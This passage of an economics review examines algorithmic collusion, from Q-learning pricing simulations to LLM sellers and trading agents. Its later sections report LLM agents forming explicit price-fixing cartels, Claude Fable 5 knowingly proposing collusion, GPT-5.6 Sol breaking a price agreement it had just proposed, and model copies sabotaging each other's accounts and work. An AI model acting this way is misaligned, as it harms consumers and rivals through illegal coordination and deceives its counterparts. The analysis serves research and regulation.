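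*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) combines design with emergence by giving agents a procedure and letting them supply the norms. In every round, each agent proposes a norm for using the resource, and the group votes on the proposals. Agents can also pay to punish others.

A norm like this protects a fishery by limiting how much each agent takes. Among sellers that choose quantities, the same kind of limit would be a cartel quota, so success in these experiments doesn't show that the agents' norms would protect outsiders.

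### Norm enforcement on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity and popularity followed many of the statistical patterns found in human online communities.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments for signs that agents enforce norms. They classified 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt other agents to act. Replies to these posts were more likely to warn against risky behaviour than replies to other posts. Most comments were neutral, though, and agreement was more common than warnings.

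Manik and Wang used crude keyword matching to identify both the posts likely to prompt action and the replies that counted as warnings. They flagged any post that contained a word from a list that included "use" and "should", so many of the flagged posts may have been harmless. They also had no data on what the agents did afterwards, so they can't tell whether the warnings deterred any of them.

It is also uncertain how much of this behaviour came from the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from emergent behaviour on the site, and cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent there.

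## Simulations of pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

Legal scholars began to warn in 2016 that pricing software might learn to collude by itself, according to the literature review in Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018). The concern became widespread because of simulations, above all one that Calvano and colleagues published in October 2020. Its agents use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that dates from 1989. Economists still disagree about what the simulation found and whether real sellers would behave like its agents.

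### The market and the agents

Two sellers offer slightly different products that cost 1 per unit. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

share = exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 0.25 for how much customers care about the difference between them, and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. At the competitive price of 1.47, each seller serves 47% of customers and 6% buy nothing. At the monopoly price of 1.93, each serves 36% and 27% buy nothing, but each seller's profit rises from 0.22 to 0.34 per round.

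Each agent chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. In each situation it keeps one estimate for each price, or 3,375 estimates in total. The discount factor is 0.95. The agents know nothing about demand, cannot communicate, and are instructed only to maximise their own profit.

The agents choose prices entirely at random at first, then gradually do so less often. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, an agent still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2% of the time after a million. The researchers stopped a run once neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took between about 400,000 rounds and several million, depending on how long the agents kept trying random prices.

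The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 runs of each. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and 0.85 in the main setting. Agents without memory, which cannot punish a rival, priced close to the competitive level. Agents that gave little weight to future profits did too. With a discount factor of 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and the gaps between the available prices could account for about 0.12 of that 0.16.

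### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues intervened after the agents had settled:

1. They forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other agent kept following its own strategy.
2. In the next round, the other agent cut its price too. The first agent, now free to choose again, also charged a low price, although its rival's last price had been high.
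3. Both agents then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they were back at the old level after five to seven rounds.

When both agents had been charging 1.78, for example, and the first was forced to cut its price, the second responded by charging about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. The cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average. Across all runs, it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

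After a small forced price cut, both agents set even lower prices in the next round before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. They never observed the grim trigger, a strategy that punishes any price cut permanently. Under that strategy, agents that experiment would soon start a permanent price war by accident, so they need strategies that can recover from a price cut.

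Collusion weakened in less favourable markets but did not disappear:

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

### Sellers that take turns

Calvano's agents set their prices simultaneously. Klein thought competing programs were unlikely to do this, so in a study published in final form in 2021, Klein had two Q-learning agents take turns. The products were identical and cost nothing to make, and each agent saw only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, including 241 at the monopoly price. When Klein forced one agent to cut its price in those 241 runs,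 prices fell for a few rounds and then jumped back, and that agent lost money overall.

With 25 possible prices, the agents almost never reached an equilibrium. They undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price, and then the cycle began again. Within each run, the same agent always made this costly jump, so its rival earned more. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark.

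Klein notes that a rule could prevent collusion in this model by making sellers update their prices at exactly the same time and forbidding them to use past prices. Simultaneous updates alone would not be enough, since Calvano's agents colluded while moving simultaneously. Forbidding the use of past prices might not be enough either, because Waltman and Kaymak's agents raised prices without memory.

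### Is the learning too slow to matter?

*Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), gives the most detailed criticism. They calculate that with a discount factor of 0.95, a seller's earnings after the first 165 rounds add less than 0.1% to the value of its profits. The agents choose at random in more than 164 of those rounds. Collusion that appears hundreds of thousands of rounds later is therefore worth almost nothing to the firm. A typical learning time in Calvano's simulations is 850,000 rounds, which would take about eight years if each round lasted five minutes.

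Early profits depend mainly on which prices the researchers make available. Most of Calvano's 15 prices are above the competitive level, so two sellers that choose among them at random already score about 0.50 on the profit index. If the list were centred on the competitive price, sellers choosing at random would earn 22% less than they would under competition.

A firm that reprices daily would have a discount factor closer to 0.9999, so about 84,500 rounds would matter instead of 165. But den Boer and colleagues found that Q-learning works worse as the discount factor approaches 1.

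They explain the slowness with a version that has only two prices, 1.47 and 1.93. Three strategies are each an equilibrium if both agents use them. The first is always to charge the low price, and the second is the grim trigger. The third, win-stay, lose-shift, is to charge the high price if both agents charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise. The last two can sustain the high price, but only once exploration has faded, because a rival that mostly chooses at random cannot reliably reward or punish. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium when agents choose at random less than 29% of the time. Even then, both agents must happen to try the high price together, often several times, before they learn that it is more profitable. This becomes less likely as exploration fades further.

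About 43% of these runs ended in one of the two collusive equilibria and 4% in permanent low prices. In the other 53%, the agents' strategies were not an equilibrium. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

### Does the forced cut prove punishment?

Den Boer and colleagues also show that the pattern after a forced price cut can be misleading. Suppose seller A charges the low price only after it has undercut B, and B charges the low price only after A has undercut it. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, and A loses money if it is reasonably patient. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, but the two strategies are not an equilibrium, because B could undercut A in every round without A ever responding.

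This objection is weaker for many of Calvano's runs. In about half of the runs in the main setting, each agent's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and the profit index in those runs averaged 0.85. At prices that high, at least one agent could earn more in the current round by undercutting, so undercutting can only have been unprofitable because of how the rival would respond later. The evidence for collusion in the strict sense is weaker in the remaining runs.

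### What happens when a rival uses another method

Both agents in these simulations use the same algorithm and settings. Den Boer and colleagues instead let Q-learning compete with Exp3, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards prices that have earned more and ignores rivals' prices. The table shows the firm's profit index over the whole period that matters to it, with a discount factor of 0.9999.

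| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. The choice of algorithm is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm that compared the two would have good reason to abandon Q-learning. With a discount factor of 0.95, all four scores are close to 0.49 because neither algorithm has time to learn much.

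### Is it a failure to explore?

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that buy and sell a storable good, as battery operators do with electricity. The agents knew only past market prices and their own payoffs, but they quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause may be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

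However, too little exploration cannot explain all the high prices. In Calvano's simulations, profits tended to be highest when agents explored extensively, though extreme amounts lowered them. With three sellers, more exploration and a lower learning rate raised the index from 0.64 to about 0.75. In den Boer's two-price market, making exploration fade 10,000 times more slowly increased the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium from about 1% to 55%.

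Asker and co-authors showed that prices also depend on what agents learn from each round. Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could require decentralised learning or intervene while the agents are learning. Klein reports that an earlier version of their study tried adding an agent that maximises social or consumer welfare, which resembles planting a committed agent in a population.

### Training before deployment

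Firms would probably not let untrained software set their prices, so Calvano and colleagues suggest that most of the learning could happen in a simulated market. To test how much would carry over, they gave new partners to agents that had already learned to collude. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then recovered to slightly below its old level. The agents settled in less than a tenth of the original time, which can still be tens of thousands of rounds. Calvano and colleagues add that profits start to rise long before learning is complete.

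Den Boer and colleagues doubt that training in advance solves the problem, because a firm has to sell to real customers to learn how they respond to prices. They also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who found that collusion broke down when agents moved from a training environment to a different market.

Tests of other algorithms have produced mixed results. Den Boer and colleagues list several studies that report collusive outcomes with more advanced forms of reinforcement learning (the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning). But they also cite Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, who found that more sophisticated algorithms tended to defect to competitive prices. Faster learning therefore doesn't necessarily make collusion more likely.

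### How general the result is

The simulations show that agents can arrive at high prices backed by punishment without being told to collude. They can't show how often this happens in real markets, because the researchers choose the algorithm, the available prices and the number of rounds. In a separate 2020 article, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk but said its seriousness was still hard to assess.

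Recent work has not settled the matter. A revised version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, argues that Q-learning leads to collusion only if sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and possible prices, and start at the same moment. Synchronising this closely, it argues, would seem to require an explicit cartel agreement. According to the paper, authorities have little reason yet to be suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out such an agreement or program them to collude.

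*Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) describes an open dispute over whether the high prices reflect coordination or poor exploration. It also notes that almost all the evidence comes from markets where every seller runs the same algorithm, and that most of those markets have only two sellers. Frick found that learned punishment made a price change unprofitable in only a minority of simulations, which is another reason not to assume that such punishment is typical.

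*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes two practical barriers to Q-learning, which often needs long training and may be exploitable by competitors. Researchers have since turned to language models, which need no such training and so largely avoid the first barrier.

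## Simulations of language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the first pricing experiment with language models. They used the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues but had GPT-4 set both prices. Each run lasted 300 periods, whereas Q-learning agents in the same market need hundreds of thousands. Later studies gave the sellers different models, goals and information, and their results conflict on whether this protects buyers.

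### The first experiment

Fish and colleagues began by checking whether the models could price at all. As the only seller in a market, GPT-3.5 failed to find the most profitable price, but GPT-4 found it reliably. With two sellers, each period works as follows:

1. Each agent receives a prompt with its goal, its cost per unit, the results of earlier periods and some notes that it wrote to itself. The results include both sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit.
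2. The agent chooses a price and writes new notes about its plans and what it has learned.
3. The demand formula turns the two prices into sales.

The prompt tells each agent to maximise long-run profit. It doesn't give the demand formula, reveal that the rival is software, or suggest retaliating or avoiding price wars. The researchers multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, chosen at random, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers.

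The agents quickly settled above the competitive price under two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The first consistently led to higher prices, closer to the joint monopoly price, and to near-monopoly profits. Neither prompt suggested colluding, so a regulator who searched the prompts for such suggestions would have found none.

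Prompt wording had a larger effect in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Agents bid below the competitive level when the prompt stressed that low winning bids are more profitable, and roughly at that level when it stressed that high bids win more often.

To find out what kept prices high, Fish and colleagues changed the agents' written reasoning and measured the effect on their next decisions. The results suggest that written concerns about a price war led agents to avoid low prices. In a statistical analysis of the prices, agents also tended to follow a rival's low price with several low prices of their own, which gradually rose. Both effects were stronger with the prompt that led to higher prices. The response to a rival's low price resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found, but the evidence of cause and effect is weaker because Fish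 and colleagues analyzed price changes that the agents made themselves, while Calvano and colleagues forced an agent to cut its price.

### Dividing products between sellers

Sellers can also collude by dividing markets between them. Lin and co-authors (2024) simulated two firms that could each make the same two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The firms ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, chose quantities and could not communicate. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each firm eventually withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply.

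An example shows why this pays. Suppose the price of each product is 10 minus the total quantity of it sold, and each firm can make one product for 1 per unit and the other for 4, with each firm's cheap product being the other's expensive one. When the firms compete in both products, each sells 4 units of its cheap product and 1 unit of its expensive one, all at a price of 5, and earns 17. If each firm drops its expensive product, it sells 4.5 units of the other at 5.50 and earns 20.25.

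A firm that re-entered its rival's market would gain only about 0.56 in that round, and would lose 3.25 in every later round if competition resumed. Re-entry is therefore unattractive if the discount factor is at least 0.15, compared with 0.44 in the two-price market from the first section, so even fairly impatient firms could keep to this kind of division. However, part of the extra profit comes from cheaper production, so profits alone would overstate the harm to customers.

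### Sellers with different goals and information

Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high even when products were unequal, demand changed randomly or rivals used other pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and changed the time horizon in the prompt to make some agents patient and others short-sighted. They also gave some agents less access to their rivals' past prices.

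Before testing these differences, they confirmed that a single agent set a price within 5% of the monopoly price, and that agents playing a single round came equally close to the competitive price. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level in the repeated game.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
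| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

As the theory of repeated pricing predicts, prices rose less when one seller was short-sighted or had less data than the other. A larger model and a smaller one still colluded, with the larger leading the way to a high price and the smaller following, but they took much longer to settle than two identical agents.

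Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning rival disrupts collusion entirely, because the two kinds of agent cannot read each other's price signals and did not reach stable high prices within 1,000 periods. But prices can be high without being stable. When the Q-learning agent kept learning, customers still paid 8% too much, slightly more than when the two sellers had unequal data.

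Adding sellers lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room for an increase. In Calvano's market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. If Keppo's market behaves similarly, the lower competitive price accounts for some of the rise from 22% to 36% with three sellers. The drop with four and five sellers is harder to explain this way.

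### Four models in one market

Competing firms may buy pricing software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* simulates this situation with the cheapest current versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. In each run, four agents act as sellers and set prices for 200 periods, and each sees everyone's prices from the last 20 periods. The experiment runs each of eleven combinations of models 20 times. Its prompt is a shortened version of the one that led to higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

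The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In the last column of the table, 1 means customers are as well off as under competition, 0 means they are as badly off as under a joint monopoly, and a negative number means they are worse off than that. All figures are averages over the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Price | Profit index | Customer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
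| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 |
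| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

In 14 of 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so high that many customers bought nothing. The profit index alone would suggest that these sellers compete hard. The agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices. Four of the 20 Gemini markets also got stuck at 3.00, the price that every Gemini agent chose in the first period. This convention harmed both buyers and sellers. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the result in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

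Opening prices explain much of the difference between models. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and then nearly stopped adjusting them, so the market price reached by then tended to last. After that point, when a rival had just undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%.

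High prices are odd if rivals seldom respond to cuts, because a cut should then be profitable. If all four agents charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.50, its profit in that period rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each rival's falls to 0.08. The agents may have kept prices high because they stopped looking for more profitable ones. If so, these markets would not meet the stricter test of collusion, which requires punishment. A large cut might still provoke a stronger response than the small ones agents usually made.

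Gemini's high opening price also raised its rivals' profits. DeepSeek sellers had a profit index of 0.24 among themselves but 0.87 when they shared a market with two Gemini sellers. The Gemini sellers in that market had an index of only 0.59, because they charged 1.85 on average while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and took more of the customers. A regulator that targeted the sellers leading prices upward would therefore have targeted the ones that gained less.

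GPT sellers, by contrast, made prices less stable. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of 120 without them. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep even Gemini's prices from settling.

The average profit index was 0.31 in markets with mixed models and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the market with one seller of each kind clearly had less collusion, and half of its runs ended close to the competitive profit. However, this result is only borderline significant after accounting for the seven mixed markets tested. The effect of combining Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of runs on consecutive days, so that row of the table is weak evidence.

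### What the agents see

Firms can connect the same model to the market in different ways. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In the first, which follows Fish and colleagues, the model receives the full price history, including the rival's prices, and sets a price in every period. In the second, it receives only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigns a probability to each possible price, and a program draws prices according to those probabilities. The second approach is cheaper because it requires fewer calls to the model.

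The two sellers offered identical products, so the seller with the lower price served every customer and the competitive price was close to cost. Customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the first method and 95% when both used the second.

Bichler and colleagues returned to a market with differentiated products and changed one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered, running each version five times. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, cut the price increase roughly in half. With all the changes together, the increase was 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

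The agents' notes changed in the same way. With full histories and visible rivals, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival, for instance how to avoid a price war, compared with 3% to 6% with summaries and hidden rivals. The researchers treat such notes as behaviour, not as a reliable account of how the model reached its decision.

Hiding rivals' prices does not always protect customers, however. In one run, a seller that saw the full history competed with one that received summaries and chose its price anew each period. When both could see the other's price, the first stayed at the price ceiling of 0.36 and the second matched it or priced one step lower. The second seller earned 66% of the profit, and customers paid almost the full monopoly price. When the second seller could not see its rival's price, it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The first seller occasionally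 cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. The average price fell to 0.26, still far above the competitive level of about 0.11.

Sellers that use other software can sometimes bring down a high price. The coin betting algorithm can work out from its rival's price what it would have earned at every other price. It priced one or two steps below the language model and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19.

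Slower algorithms fared worse against the language model that received summaries. It took 71% to 72% of the profit against four standard learning methods over 2,000 periods, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Customers kept 72% to 84% of the gains from trade in these markets. Firms may therefore adopt language models for pricing even where this doesn't lead to collusion, and there could then be more markets in which every seller uses one.

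### Does mixing models protect buyers?

Keppo and colleagues recommend using diverse algorithms as a safeguard against collusion, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* finds no general benefit from diversity. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Models | Sellers | Periods | Identical sellers | Mixed sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-4 | 2 | 300 | above competitive price, profits up to near monopoly | still above competitive price |
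| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 2 to 5 | 1,000 against Q-learning | 0% to 36% above competitive price | 2% to 21% above |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | cheap Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek | 4 | 200 | profit index −0.15 to 0.79 | profit index −0.11 to 0.92 |
| Bichler and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 to 4 | 300 to 2,000 | from near competitive price to the ceiling | from near competitive price to the ceiling |

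The studies disagree partly because they varied different features of the agents. Keppo and colleagues mostly gave the same model different goals or information, which in theory makes collusion harder. *Who Leads and Who Collects* gave different models the same goal and information. The theoretical effect of this is less clear, since two patient sellers can sustain a high price whichever company built their software.

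The studies also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare each mixed pair with two patient agents, so replacing one patient agent with a short-sighted one appears to cut the price increase from 22% to 10%. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the models in it. By that method, the baseline for the patience experiment would be 11%, the average of 22% for two patient agents and 0% for two short-sighted ones, and mixing would have made almost no difference. Customers gained because one seller was short-sighted, and they would have gained more if both had been.

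A rule requiring competitors to use different models could help customers if it replaced some collusive models with competitive ones, but could harm them if it brought a model like Gemini into a market of DeepSeek sellers. In the table for the four models, customers did better with four DeepSeek sellers than with any mixture that included two Gemini sellers.

Other evidence also suggests that using different brands of model does little by itself to prevent collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors (2026) repeated Lin's experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly to study governance. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

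The number of sellers may matter more, but here too the results conflict. Four identical agents raised prices by 11% in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, while four Claude sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* charged about 43% more than the competitive price. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four identical sellers with full price histories kept their prices at the ceiling from period 74 onward. Three such sellers went through repeated price wars and recoveries, and markets of three sellers with different access to information ended close to the competitive price. The experiments differ in model, prompts and length, and single runs cannot show whether a difference comes from market size or chance.

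The newest models may behave differently. When Bichler and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra without reasoning, two sellers with different histories both kept their prices at the ceiling and split the profit equally. With moderate reasoning, the price was only slightly lower, but one seller took 96% of the profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* used small models with little or no reasoning, so its ranking of the four companies' models is weak evidence of how their strongest models would behave.

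### When agents agree openly

The sellers in these studies could respond to each other's prices but not exchange messages, so any collusion was tacit. In other experiments, agents could write to one another, and some openly agreed on prices. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement of this kind between firms for a violation.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents that all pay the same wholesale price and try to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One of them wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

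After the researchers removed every direct communication channel between the agents, the agents still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion. But competing sellers with equal costs and identical products would also charge the same price, so the match is evidence of collusion only if the price was well above cost.

The agents' similarity can also lower everyone's reward, as it did in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment.

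The same account describes sabotage in a separate experiment unrelated to pricing. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. With the Mythos 5 model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

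*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes an auction simulation in which a seller running on Grok 4 assigned asking prices to the other sellers and proposed taking turns at winning. It also told another seller to sit out when trading was unprofitable. A second model, o3, rated the conduct 10 out of 10 for illegality. That rating is only a model's opinion, but fixing prices and taking turns at winning are standard cartel methods.

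The company Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench Arena, a longer business simulation in which models can make such agreements. It is based on a single-player test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year. In the Arena, several models manage competing machines at the same location and can email, trade and send each other money. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel there.

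Models differ in how readily they fix prices. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that over five Arena runs, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan was "technically collusion, which is risky", and then went ahead. It could evidently identify the plan as collusion, so ignorance doesn't explain what it did.

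Agents that agree on a price may also break the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 emailed each other under pseudonyms. They all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

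Each seller has the incentive to undercut its rivals that theory describes. If 300 customers split evenly among three machines at $2.15, each seller earns $65, but a seller that charges $2.14 and attracts all 300 earns $192. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the single-player test.

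## Simulations of trading and market-making algorithms

Informed traders in a financial market can collude without raising prices, by trading less on what they know about an asset's value. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, can collude by keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. Both practices cost other investors money, and when informed traders hold back, prices also become less accurate.

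### How traders and market makers collude

Suppose investors expect an asset to be worth 100, but two traders learn that it is worth 112. Each unit they buy raises the price by 1.

| Each trader buys | Price | Profit per trader | Gap between price and true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units (competition) | 108 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 units (cartel) | 106 | 18 | 6 |

If one trader buys 4 units and the other buys 3, the first earns 20 and the second earns 15. Each is therefore tempted to buy more, just as sellers are tempted to undercut each other. If both buy less, the people who sell to them receive 106 instead of 108.

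Market makers earn the spread, the gap between their selling and buying prices. Even competing market makers need a spread, because some customers know more than they do. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110, a fifth of customers know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. The asset is worth 102 on average when a customer buys and 98 when a customer sells. A market maker that sells at 102 and buys at 98 breaks even, so only a spread above 4 is supracompetitive.

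### Speculators that learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with four kinds of participant:

1. Two speculators, both Q-learning agents, know exactly what the asset is worth.
2. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
3. Inattentive investors ignore news. They buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above.
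4. A market maker sees only the combined orders of speculators and noise traders. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding the asset against the risk of mispricing it.

Each asset lasts one period, like an option about to expire, and then its true value becomes known. A speculator sees the current value and remembers the previous period's price and value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values in each period and 15 order sizes, it must learn 46,500 estimates, compared with 3,375 in the pricing simulations of Calvano and colleagues. The researchers ran each market 1,000 times and stopped a run once no strategy had changed for a million periods.

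With little noise trading and many inattentive investors, the speculators' profit index averaged about 0.75, but their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level because even a perfect cartel gains little in such a market. In the example above, the cartel gains 12.5%, whereas a joint monopoly in Calvano's market earns over 50% more than competing sellers.

### Punishment triggered by prices

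The speculators cannot see each other's orders, but when there is little noise, a price that moves unusually far towards the true value suggests that somebody traded heavily. Dou and colleagues tested the speculators' response by adding an unexpected order to the noise trading after the agents had settled. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both speculators trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts. Some of this punishment continued for a second period, even though the agents remember only one period.

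Nobody had cheated in this test, so the speculators punished each other by mistake, much as sellers do in the Green and Porter model when they can't tell whether they lost an order by chance or because of a rival's secret discount. In another test, the researchers forced one speculator to trade more for a single period. Its profit rose immediately, but then both speculators traded aggressively and their profits fell. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' memory, the punishment disappeared and the profit index fell to zero.

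The agents can learn this without understanding it. Aggressive trading looks best at first, while everyone trades at random, but it earns less and less once everyone does it. By experimenting occasionally, the agents then learn that trading less aggressively earns more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. If both agents do so, the price moves moderately again, which leads them to keep trading this way.

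### A shared learning bias

With heavy noise trading, the profit index was also high, but the agents behaved differently. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more, it earned a higher profit and its rival did not react. The speculator still returned to its smaller orders in the next period, forgoing profit because its estimate of what larger orders earn was wrong.

The error arises because agents learn differently from good and bad luck. Suppose noise traders push the price in the earlier example up by a further 20. A trader that bought 4 units loses 64, while one that bought 3 under the cartel loses 42. After the larger loss, an agent lowers its estimate of large orders and seldom tries them again, so the low estimate stays uncorrected. If noise traders instead push the price down by 20, the large order earns 96. The agent then repeats it often, and later results correct the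 high estimate. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so agents tend to abandon them too early, and both agents profit because both make this mistake.

Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of price-triggered punishment. They also prove when such punishment is possible, and the simulations agree with the theory:

| Market | Can punishment work in theory? | What sustained extra profits in simulations |
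|---|---|---|
| Many inattentive investors, little noise | yes | punishment |
| Many inattentive investors, much noise | no | learning bias |
| Few inattentive investors, any noise | no | learning bias |

When there are few inattentive investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the true value from orders. Speculators must then trade cautiously even if they compete, and the price reveals too little about their orders for anyone to detect cheating.

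More noise lowered the index when punishment sustained collusion and raised it when the learning bias did, so profits were highest at the lowest and highest noise levels. The 2025 paper reports some extra profit at every noise level, whereas Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes collusion at low and high noise "but not in the middle". Making agents care more about future profits strengthened collusion sustained by punishment, as the folk theorem predicts, but had little effect on collusion sustained by the learning bias. Adding speculators, up to nine in total, weakened both kinds of collusion, though when there was little noise the decline began only with four speculators.

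### Who pays, and how much it matters

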